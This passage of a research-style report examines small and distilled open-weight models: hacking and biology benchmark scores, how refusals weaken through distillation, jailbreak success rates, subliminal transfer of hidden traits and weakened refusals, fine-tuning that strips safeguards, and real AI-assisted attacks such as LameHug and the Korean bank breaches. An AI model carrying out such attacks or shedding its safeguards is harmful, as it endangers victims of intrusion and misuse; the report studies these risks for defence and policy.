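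Each of these testers has something to sell. Fort's main conclusion is that the surrounding system matters more than access to one company's best model, and AISLE's business depends on that being true. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, and its article ends by recommending that users combine such tools with AI. The trainer behind the rerun sells a course on building AI systems like the one in the experiment. Fort published the models' answers and the program, and clearbluejar published the results of individual runs, so others can check the main results.

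Nohl's *Beyond Fable* tested how far a frontier model's guidance can help in reviewing business software. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reviewed two web applications on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. In a financial application, it reported 49 possible flaws, the same number as the much larger GLM-5, while Opus 4.6 reported 43. In a voting application, it reported 34, while GLM-5 reported 19 and Opus 4.6 reported 26. Nohl did not verify every finding, so the counts may include many false alarms and don't show that the models were equally good.

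The small model also had help from a frontier model, which planned the review from lists of files and other descriptions of the software, then divided the work into six narrow tasks. In a similar comparison, the small model Gemma 4 26B gave incomplete results when given the whole review as one task. An attacker could use the same arrangement and keep the target's code on a private machine, though the company that runs the frontier model could still see the plan.

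### Writing exploits and breaking into machines

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) provides the most useful evidence on a small model's ability to carry out attacks. It covers an open model with 32 billion parameters that Meta designed for programming. Meta compared it with three much larger open models. Each model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at every challenge, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

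| Test | Code World Model (32B) | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder (480B) | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: professional hacking puzzles solved, of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Private exploitation tasks solved, of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hack The Box machines fully compromised, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average share of steps completed on those machines | 41% | 54% | 54% | 42% |

The 32-billion-parameter model did about as well as the larger ones at self-contained puzzles. All four failed to take over any of the practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for security professionals, even though Meta told them which kinds of flaw were present and gave them the result of any step they couldn't complete. On the private tasks, Meta reports that the models lost track of long attacks, guessed instead of using debugging tools, and could not go beyond well-known techniques.

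These results fit the pattern in AISI's tests, where open models lagged further behind on long attacks than on separate tasks. The results may be out of date, because the comparison models are all from 2025 and newer small models such as Gemma 4 31B may do better. CAISI now lists Cybench among its historical benchmarks. Meta tested the model only as released, whereas a determined attacker might fine-tune it for hacking.

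OpenAI did run that kind of test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had expert knowledge, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not have built such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could, with one version for hacking and another for biology.

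For the hacking version, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions and gave it a command line and a web browser. Its score on harder, professional puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below that of o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. They fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention on a live network.

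The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches, none of which is specific to hacking. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in general tool use, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on hacking alone added little.

In April 2026, eight months after this study, Fort found that gpt-oss-120b could explain the subtle OpenBSD flaw when given the relevant code. The same model had failed on every simulated network, even after OpenAI gave it specialised training. A model's skill at recognising flaws is therefore a poor guide to how well it can carry out an attack.

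OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed both versions and concluded that neither reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI expects a significant increase in the risk of severe harm. The researchers fine-tuned only the larger model, so the study has no worst-case result for gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a consumer graphics card. The smaller model would probably have done worse with the same training, but these figures don't establish its limits.

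Both companies also judged their models partly by comparing them with existing open models. Meta concluded that its model added no frontier risk beyond theirs, and OpenAI found that another open model usually scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that, by this standard, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them appearing to add much risk, if each model was only slightly more capable than the last. They also thought that even small open models might reach "High" capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

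### Biological knowledge and laboratory work

Meta's report also gives biology scores for a small open model. The Virology Capabilities Test has questions about practical problems in virology experiments, and Meta used the 101 that need no images. Two related tests cover work with dangerous human pathogens and general molecular biology. A question may have several correct answers.

| Test | Human experts | Code World Model (32B) | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder (480B) | gpt-oss-120b |
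|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.0% | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 31.2% | 39.4% | 33.2% | 48.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33.0% | 32.7% | 41.8% | 38.5% | 47.4% |

A model that runs on one graphics card matched the experts' scores on all three tests, even though Meta had built it for programming. The margins of error are wide, at 6 to 8 points for the small model. The expert scores are low because the questions are difficult and specialised, so matching them still means getting most questions wrong. Someone who relied on the model for a series of problems would often get bad advice, and a novice would struggle to tell which advice was bad.

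The small model scored 17 points lower than gpt-oss-120b on virology. Size can't fully explain the gap, even though larger models can store more facts, because Qwen3-Coder has four times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b and scored 15 points lower. Training data and reasoning ability must matter too, so a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters might do better than this programming model.

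Another of Meta's tests supports the earlier point that a small model can look up facts it hasn't stored. Answering the test's questions usually requires a particular scientific paper. When Meta gave the models a tool to search a collection of papers, their accuracy rose sharply, and the 32-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Qwen3-Coder. Meta had made sure the collection included the relevant papers, so the search was easier than it would be for someone who didn't know what to look for.

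OpenAI's worst-case training improved gpt-oss-120b's biological capability more than its hacking capability. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to answer questions it had refused, to search the web, and to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. Much of the improvement came from answering those questions and searching the web. On written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the modified model scored higher than experts, who got about 20%. The modified model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though it had been trained for that task.

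The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other three biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than an updated DeepSeek-R1 with web search. OpenAI didn't give the other open models the same specialised training, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could get from them.

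Whether a model outperforms experts depends heavily on the test and on the experts. On Meta's virology questions, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b scored almost twice as high as the experts. In OpenAI's tests of protocol errors, which asked for short written answers, the modified version scored below the 80th percentile of experts. Meta's expert figure for molecular biology is the median score instead. One of OpenAI's tests used protocols that experts had carried out and that were not available online, so a model could not have memorized the answers or looked them up.

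The biology section of CAISI's study of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The study therefore can't determine how much open models know about biology.

Developers describe Muse Glimmer and the DeepSeek-R1 students as distilled, but none of the studies described here compared these models with their teachers on biology or hacking tests. Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters, in August 2026 after distilling it from its larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, but this rating doesn't show how much of the teacher's dangerous ability the student gained.

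OpenAI defines a model's biological capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Neither OpenAI's study nor Meta's report measured this directly, since both scored written answers rather than novices' laboratory work. A direct test would randomly assign novices to work with a model or with ordinary web search alone, then compare how many in each group completed the same harmless laboratory procedures. A trial with a frontier model would not establish how much a small model helps. The small model might give worse advice, but if novices struggled mainly with handling cells and equipment, the choice of model might make little difference.

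## Experiments on whether safeguards survive distillation and release

A small model that could help with an attack is less dangerous if it refuses to. Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests after the models have acquired most of their abilities. Distillation can copy the abilities without the refusals, since a training set of correct solutions to mathematics problems, for example, contains no refusals.

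DeepSeek gave R1 its safety training near the end of training, in the last 400 steps of the second round of reinforcement learning. A separate model, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, helped score R1's replies. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company had already collected the reasoning traces for its distillation training set from an earlier version of the model, and it kept only those that reached correct answers. The rest of the set covered general requests and may include some refusals, but DeepSeek doesn't list refusals as a category. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek documented no safety training for the distilled models.

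A student can also keep refusals that its starting model had. DeepSeek reports that only the 70-billion-parameter student started from a chat model, Llama 3.3, which Meta had trained to refuse. The other five started from base models without chat training, so they had few refusals to keep.

### The teacher's own safeguards

DeepSeek published a safety assessment of R1 with the *Nature* version of its paper. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, such as discrimination, drug dealing and cybercrime, and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions across the two languages. They then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around refusal training. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged unsafe.

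| Model | Asked directly | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with external filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |

The filter is a program that DeepSeek runs on its own service. It checks each user's message against a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to V3 for review. It blocks nearly all the jailbreaks, but it is not part of R1's weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets the unfiltered version in the row above. The figures for the closed models include whatever filters their developers use, so comparing them with unfiltered R1 is somewhat unequal.

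DeepSeek describes R1's safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. This is fair for direct questions, but R1 fails almost three times as often as GPT-4o against jailbreaks. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found that R1 answered many unsafe prompts, and reports some evidence that R1 is much less safe than V3. A student model that copied R1's behaviour perfectly would therefore still have weak safeguards.

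### The students compared with their base models

The 70-billion-parameter student is the cleanest test of how distillation affects existing refusals, because it started as a chat model. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Llama 3.3, R1 and others on four sets of harmful requests. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts based on government rules and company policies. The other three sets cover cyberattacks (377 prompts), misuse of a tool that runs code (500) and attempts to trick someone in a conversation (200). The table gives the percentage of safe responses, so higher is better.

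| Model | AIR-Bench | Cyberattacks | Running code | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (base) | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama student, 70B | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 70.1 | 80.9 | 95.4 | 95.0 |

The student was less safe than its base model, Llama 3.3, on all four tests. The largest drop by far was 27 points, in running code. The student was not always less safe than its teacher, R1, and gave safe responses to cyberattack requests three times as often. Llama 3.3's safeguards were already poor before distillation, and it helped with most of the cyberattack requests.

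Zhou and colleagues also measured how useful the unsafe answers were. When the student and Llama 3.3 both answered harmful AIR-Bench questions, automatic graders rated the student's answers as more helpful. In the phishing conversations, the student's skill averaged 1.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 1.61 for Llama 3.3 and 2.89 for R1. A more capable model can therefore do more harm even if it refuses just as often. On most tests, the R1 models' reasoning traces were less safe than their final answers. Users of an open model can read the whole trace, so they may see harmful content even when the final answer is a refusal.

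In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company China Unicom tested all six students on a Chinese benchmark. The table shows how often each model declined risky questions and how often it gave harmful answers, before and after distillation.

| Student | Declined, before → after (%) | Harmful answers, before → after (%) |
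|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen, 7B | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama, 8B | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen, 14B | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen, 32B | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama, 70B | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation harmed safety, but the rate of harmful answers fell in four students and rose in two. Their stronger evidence is a multiple-choice test of recognising risky content, on which four of the six students did worse than the comparison models. Those models are all chat versions, and five of the students did not start from those versions. The comparison therefore shows how the students differ from an ordinary chat model of the same size, not what distillation removed. The benchmark covers topics such as discrimination and commercial violations, so it is a poor guide to how the students would respond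 to requests about weapons.

### Distillation on harmless data

Other experiments started with student models that already refused harmful requests. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families better at those tasks but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The increase in compliance is partly an effect of fine-tuning in general, since researchers have also found it after fine-tuning on harmless text written by people.

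Training on a teacher's safe answers doesn't reliably make a student model safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training students to copy o1-mini's responses, which was meant to make them safer in several languages, made them easier to jailbreak. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), students learned from a teacher's written reasoning about safety rules but were still less safe than the teacher. The paper attributes part of that gap to behavior the students retained from their base models.

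Distillation can make a student more compliant in some respects and less compliant in others. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a model distilled from a reasoning teacher was worse than the ordinary chat version at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It gave in to jailbreaks on moral questions more often, but it also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the chat version. It also leaked private information less often.

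A developer can restore refusals with further training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and all six students on about 50,000 safety instructions and reasoning traces. The models then declined risky questions 18 percentage points more often, with no significant loss of reasoning ability. But in *ThinkSafe* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter student became safer after training on another model's safety data but reasoned noticeably worse.

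Safety training that repairs a distilled model's refusals can still leave gaps. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports tests of two safety-tuned versions of the same student model. Both refused every explicit harmful request. When the testers scattered the request in fragments through a long text, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe. Refusals of harmless prompts also rose from 1.6% to 41% and 36%, respectively, which gives a developer who wants a popular model a reason to skip such training.

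### Subliminal learning

A student model can also pick up traits that aren't visible in its training data, an effect Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls or a tendency to give harmful advice, then had it write number sequences, code or reasoning traces. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student often acquired the trait, whereas students trained on an ordinary model's output did not.

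The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same base model. A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical argument shows why that matters. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ, and the matrix J describes how a model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its parameters. The gap between the teacher's outputs and the student's is then about JΔ. A training step that reduces this gap moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether that direction agrees with the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

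Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the prompts are about. The change Δ includes whatever gave the teacher its trait. If the two models started from unrelated parameters, they share no Δ and the argument doesn't apply.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with number sequences and confirmed the main result. The effect varied greatly between models. It was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Sequences of chess moves also carried the preferences, though less strongly.

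Later work shows that subliminal learning does not strictly require a shared base model, but the effect is usually slight without one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models and counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal exceeded that of every control student. With identical base models of 160 million parameters, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median gain in those runs was 35 percentage points. With different starting parameters and a different order of training data, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between two different model designs, it happened in 14% of runs, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

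Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training shortcut that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. Most experiments used it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect vanished when they trained every parameter, and usually faded when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reran the comparison with the training speed tuned separately for each setting. With about 26,000 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with every parameter trained named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest add-on. Training every parameter did transfer the preference when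 they used far more data, so the effect isn't purely an artifact of LoRA. Large-scale distillation, which uses a lot of data, could therefore transmit hidden traits too.

One experiment applied the idea directly to refusals. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two 7-billion-parameter chat models, had them answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained fresh copies of the same models on the answers. They measured the share of the damage that passed to the student:

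τ = (student's harmful-answer rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher answered 92% of harmful test prompts, up from 4%. Its student answered 60%, compared with 6% for a control student, so τ, the student's increase over the control divided by the teacher's increase, was 54/88, or 0.61. For Llama 2, τ was 0.32, and very little passed to the student until the teacher had almost stopped refusing. König and colleagues didn't test teachers altered in unrelated ways, so general damage may explain part of the effect. The weakened teachers' harmless answers may also have differed in tone, which would help explain the transfer.

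These findings matter most to a developer who trains a model on the output of a modified copy of that same model. That developer would have to test the student's behaviour as well as check the training text for harmful content. The findings matter less for the R1 students, which were built on base models from Alibaba and Meta, whereas R1 was built on DeepSeek's own. An outsider's student would also have a different base model from a closed teacher, so the teacher's safeguards are unlikely to reach it through this hidden channel.

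### What changes at download

Refusal training teaches a model when to decline but leaves its underlying knowledge and skills in place. Undoing it doesn't require teaching the model anything dangerous, so it takes far less data and computing than creating those skills did, much as 1,000 examples were enough to bring out reasoning that a base model already had. For example, OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss-120b answered biology questions that the released model always refused.

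Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make them harder to remove. They report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. A closed model's developer can suspend users, add filters or withdraw a faulty version, as OpenAI did with an update of GPT-4o in April 2025. Nobody can do the same for downloaded copies of an open model, and its developer cannot monitor their use.

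This problem is worse for small models. A company that hosts a model as large as R1 could run a filter like DeepSeek's, but people can run a model that fits on a home graphics card themselves, with no host to filter it.

Some open models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the large open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it. Closed models have weaknesses too. Another group, Far.ai, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked broadly on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the companies that run those models can fix such flaws.

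### Removing the ability before release

Developers of open models can do better than refusal training by releasing a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about those topics than unfiltered ones and did as well on unrelated tasks.

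The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over up to 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining, many of which fail within a few dozen steps. Filtering works better because the attacker has to teach the model knowledge it lacks, which is harder than changing how it behaves.

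The protection has limits. By the formula used earlier, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about nine hours on one H100 chip, so an attacker's main obstacle is finding suitable text rather than paying for computing. DeepSeek's distillation set was about 14 times as large, and the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would protect against training on that scale. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. This gap is serious for small models, which already depend on outside documents for specialised facts.

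Casper and colleagues, whose survey shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, report that the filtering in that paper took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, although the filter also discarded many harmless documents. They also report that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data appeared ineffective. It is also unclear whether filtering could limit hacking skills, which overlap heavily with skills that defenders and ordinary programmers need.

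Distillation can help remove an ability from a model. Developers sometimes try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject through further training, but a little fine-tuning usually brings the subject back, because the unlearning mostly hides the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues trained a student with random starting parameters on the outputs of a model that had unlearned a subject. The student copied the teacher's visible behaviour but not its hidden ability, so later fine-tuning could recover much less.

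Training a student from random parameters takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried a method that needs less, starting the student as a copy of the unlearned model with its parameters partly scrambled. More scrambling made the removal harder to reverse but required more computing to restore the useful abilities. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing. That result comes from small experiments on language and arithmetic. The method also made unlearning harder to reverse on a test of weapons-related knowledge, but this is less direct evidence about a capable modern model.

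A student doesn't learn what its teacher's outputs don't show, which explains both how distillation loses refusals and how it can remove a dangerous ability. Whether it removes the ability also depends on what the student already knows. Lee and colleagues' students began with random or scrambled parameters, whereas DeepSeek's began as base models that Alibaba and Meta had already trained. Fine-tuning such a model on harmless answers would leave most of its knowledge in place. A developer who wants the protection has to pay for much more training than DeepSeek did, and the protection covers only that developer's model, not the unfiltered ones that people can already download.

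## Case reports of release, copying, misuse and tracking

DeepSeek released the models distilled from R1 on January 20, 2025, the date listed in Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B*. Anyone could download them without asking permission. The smallest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, shows how much of a model's later spread outsiders can see.

### One student's copies and descendants

In early March 2025, DeepSeek's Hugging Face page for the 1.5-billion-parameter student had 989 likes and listed the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the model. By July 2026 the student had about 1,500 likes and 650,300 downloads in the previous 30 days, according to DEV.co's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B*, which repeats Hugging Face's figures. DeepSeek had not updated the model since February 2025. The 32-billion-parameter student had 1.62 million downloads in a Hugging Face listing from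 March 2025.

These download figures don't measure the number of users. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so one server that fetches the model at every restart can add hundreds of downloads. The count also excludes people who use copies stored elsewhere. Unity's *DeepSeek*, a page for users of a university computing cluster, shows that the cluster's staff saved copies of all six distilled student models on February 10, 2025. Researchers there can use those copies without contacting Hugging Face again.

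People also began to repackage the student within weeks. Unsloth AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-GGUF* offers compressed versions, the smallest of which is 753 megabytes, and gives the licence as Apache 2.0 instead of MIT. Alcoft's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-GGUF* has no description but keeps the link to the original, and it had 612 downloads in a month. A version for Apple computers, mlx-community's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B*, had 42,043. Hugging Face's family tree apparently lists that version as one of 17 fine-tuned models, although it seems to be the same model in another file format. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of Cortex's *deepseek-r1-distill-qwen-1.5b*.

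Some descendants are more capable than the model DeepSeek released. *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepScaleR, which a Berkeley group made by training the R1 student further with reinforcement learning. The training raised its score on AIME 2024 from about 29% to 43%. Somebody else then uploaded a copy of DeepScaleR under another account, where it had 14 downloads in a month. The copy's description still names its ancestor, but the uploader could have deleted that information. Hugging Face relies on uploaders to declare which model theirs came from. An investigator could check whether a model is an undeclared descendant by comparing its parameters with the original's, since fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, but would have to find the file first.

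A regulator could learn from these records when DeepSeek released the student model and on what terms, which public copies are labelled as derived from it, and roughly how popular each copy was in a given month. The records don't show how many copies exist, who has them or what anyone has made from them in private. Hugging Face probably knows more, such as which accounts and network addresses requested the files.

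Hugging Face is also only one of several sources for the students. Xinference, a program that runs models, can download them from ModelScope, a site run by Alibaba, according to its documentation page *deepseek-r1-distill-qwen*. LM Studio's *deepseek-r1-distill-qwen-32b* page gives a separate count of 24,100 downloads for the 32-billion-parameter student. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B* offers that student online for $0.15 per million output tokens, so people can use it without downloading it. A regulator tracking these models would have to combine records from all these companies, in several countries, and would still miss copies that people passed on directly.

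### How widely companies use Chinese open models

Ordinary business use is hard to measure too. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open models. They concluded that American companies already use these models widely but that much of the use "is hard to track" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into a product without disclosing where the model came from.

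*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and that DoorDash estimated it would take six months to replace one of them. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, so sales figures would not have revealed that they were using the models.

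Three companies are too few to show how common such use is across the economy. But the committees had to request documents and briefings to learn what even these well-known companies were running. Tracking a small model on a private computer would be much harder, because an investigator wouldn't know whom to ask.

### Attacks and demonstrations

Reports of misuse include both real attacks and researchers' demonstrations. One early attack used a model small enough to run on one graphics card. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that someone had e-mailed malware called LameHug to government offices. The malware sent plain-language requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, through Hugging Face's online service. It then ran the commands the model wrote, which collected information about the computer and copied documents. CERT-UA linked the attack with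 moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

LameHug was used in a real attack, apparently for espionage rather than ordinary crime. A competent programmer could have written the commands that the model produced, so the model probably added little to what the attackers could do. The malware also depended on an outside host, which could have cut off its access to the model. An attacker could have avoided that weakness by running the same model on a private server.

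PromptLock was a demonstration by researchers at New York University. It used gpt-oss-20b to write scripts that searched, copied and encrypted a victim's files. The researchers uploaded it to a malware-checking site during testing, and in August 2025 the security company ESET announced it as the first ransomware powered by AI. The researchers then identified it as their own prototype. PromptLock shows that a 20-billion-parameter model can write working parts of ransomware, but not that criminals were using one to do so.

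In a much more serious attack in autumn 2026, someone broke into several South Korean banks and other financial companies. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the breaches exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. The security company CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker, according to *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026). Police had not yet determined whether one person or an organised group was responsible.

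CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that automates security testing. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, lists three models that the attacker used with it: DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. They ran in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The case is good evidence that attackers now use large open models in damaging intrusions. It provides little evidence about small ones, since GLM-5.3 is far too large for a home computer, and Lee doesn't report whether the attacker ran the models privately or through a host. CrowdStrike's list doesn't establish which model did the important work.

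South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI had made hacking easy for people without specialised skills. The attack doesn't prove this, because nobody had identified the attacker, who may have been an expert. In the tests described earlier, open models did worse on long attacks than on separate tasks, but those tests gave them much less help than a purpose-built tool and a skilled user could.

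### When reports don't name the model

Accounts of the Korean attack differ in how fully they identify the models involved. Smalley's article of October 6 named ARTEX but no model. Two days later, Lee listed all three models from CrowdStrike's findings. The foreword of the House report mentions a DeepSeek model. A researcher who counted cases from Smalley's article alone would have had no evidence that an open model was involved.

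The frequency with which reports name small models is not a reliable guide to how often criminals use them. The models used by LameHug and PromptLock could be identified because the programs contained requests addressed to those models. Fraudulent e-mails that someone writes with a model at home contain no such requests, and the victim may not know that AI was involved.

Misuse of closed models is also easier to discover, because their developers can search their records. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models for making fake sexual images. It named defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The attacks had passed through Microsoft's cloud, which gave it records that no company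 has for a model run on a private graphics card.

The small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare, but it isn't evidence that misuse is common. Investigators may recover a model's name from malware, a seized computer or the attacker's server. If many large attacks already used small local models, investigators should gradually find some of these traces.

### Allegations of unauthorised distillation

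Tracking is easier before a student model exists, because a developer has to query a closed model to distil it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. One network operated more than 20,000 such accounts at once. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

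CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. A third of this would be about 8 to 21 times the size of DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set, using the Epoch AI estimate of 6.4 billion tokens that CNAS relies on. That is roughly one order of magnitude, though CNAS argues that even a third would exceed the set "by orders of magnitude". The companies' shares of the exchanges were far from equal in Anthropic's account. The table multiplies each company's total by Lambert's average of about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and compares the result with the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used for its six student models.

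| Company | Exchanges, at least | Estimated tokens (billions) | Multiple of the R1 students' training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 | 7 to 20 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122 to 325 | 28 to 76 |

DeepSeek's total is only about 1% of the exchanges, but it covers one American developer and only the activity that Anthropic detected, so the true total could be much larger. Even a small total can be valuable. Muennighoff and colleagues brought out much of a model's reasoning ability with 1,000 examples, so token counts show a campaign's scale better than its benefit.

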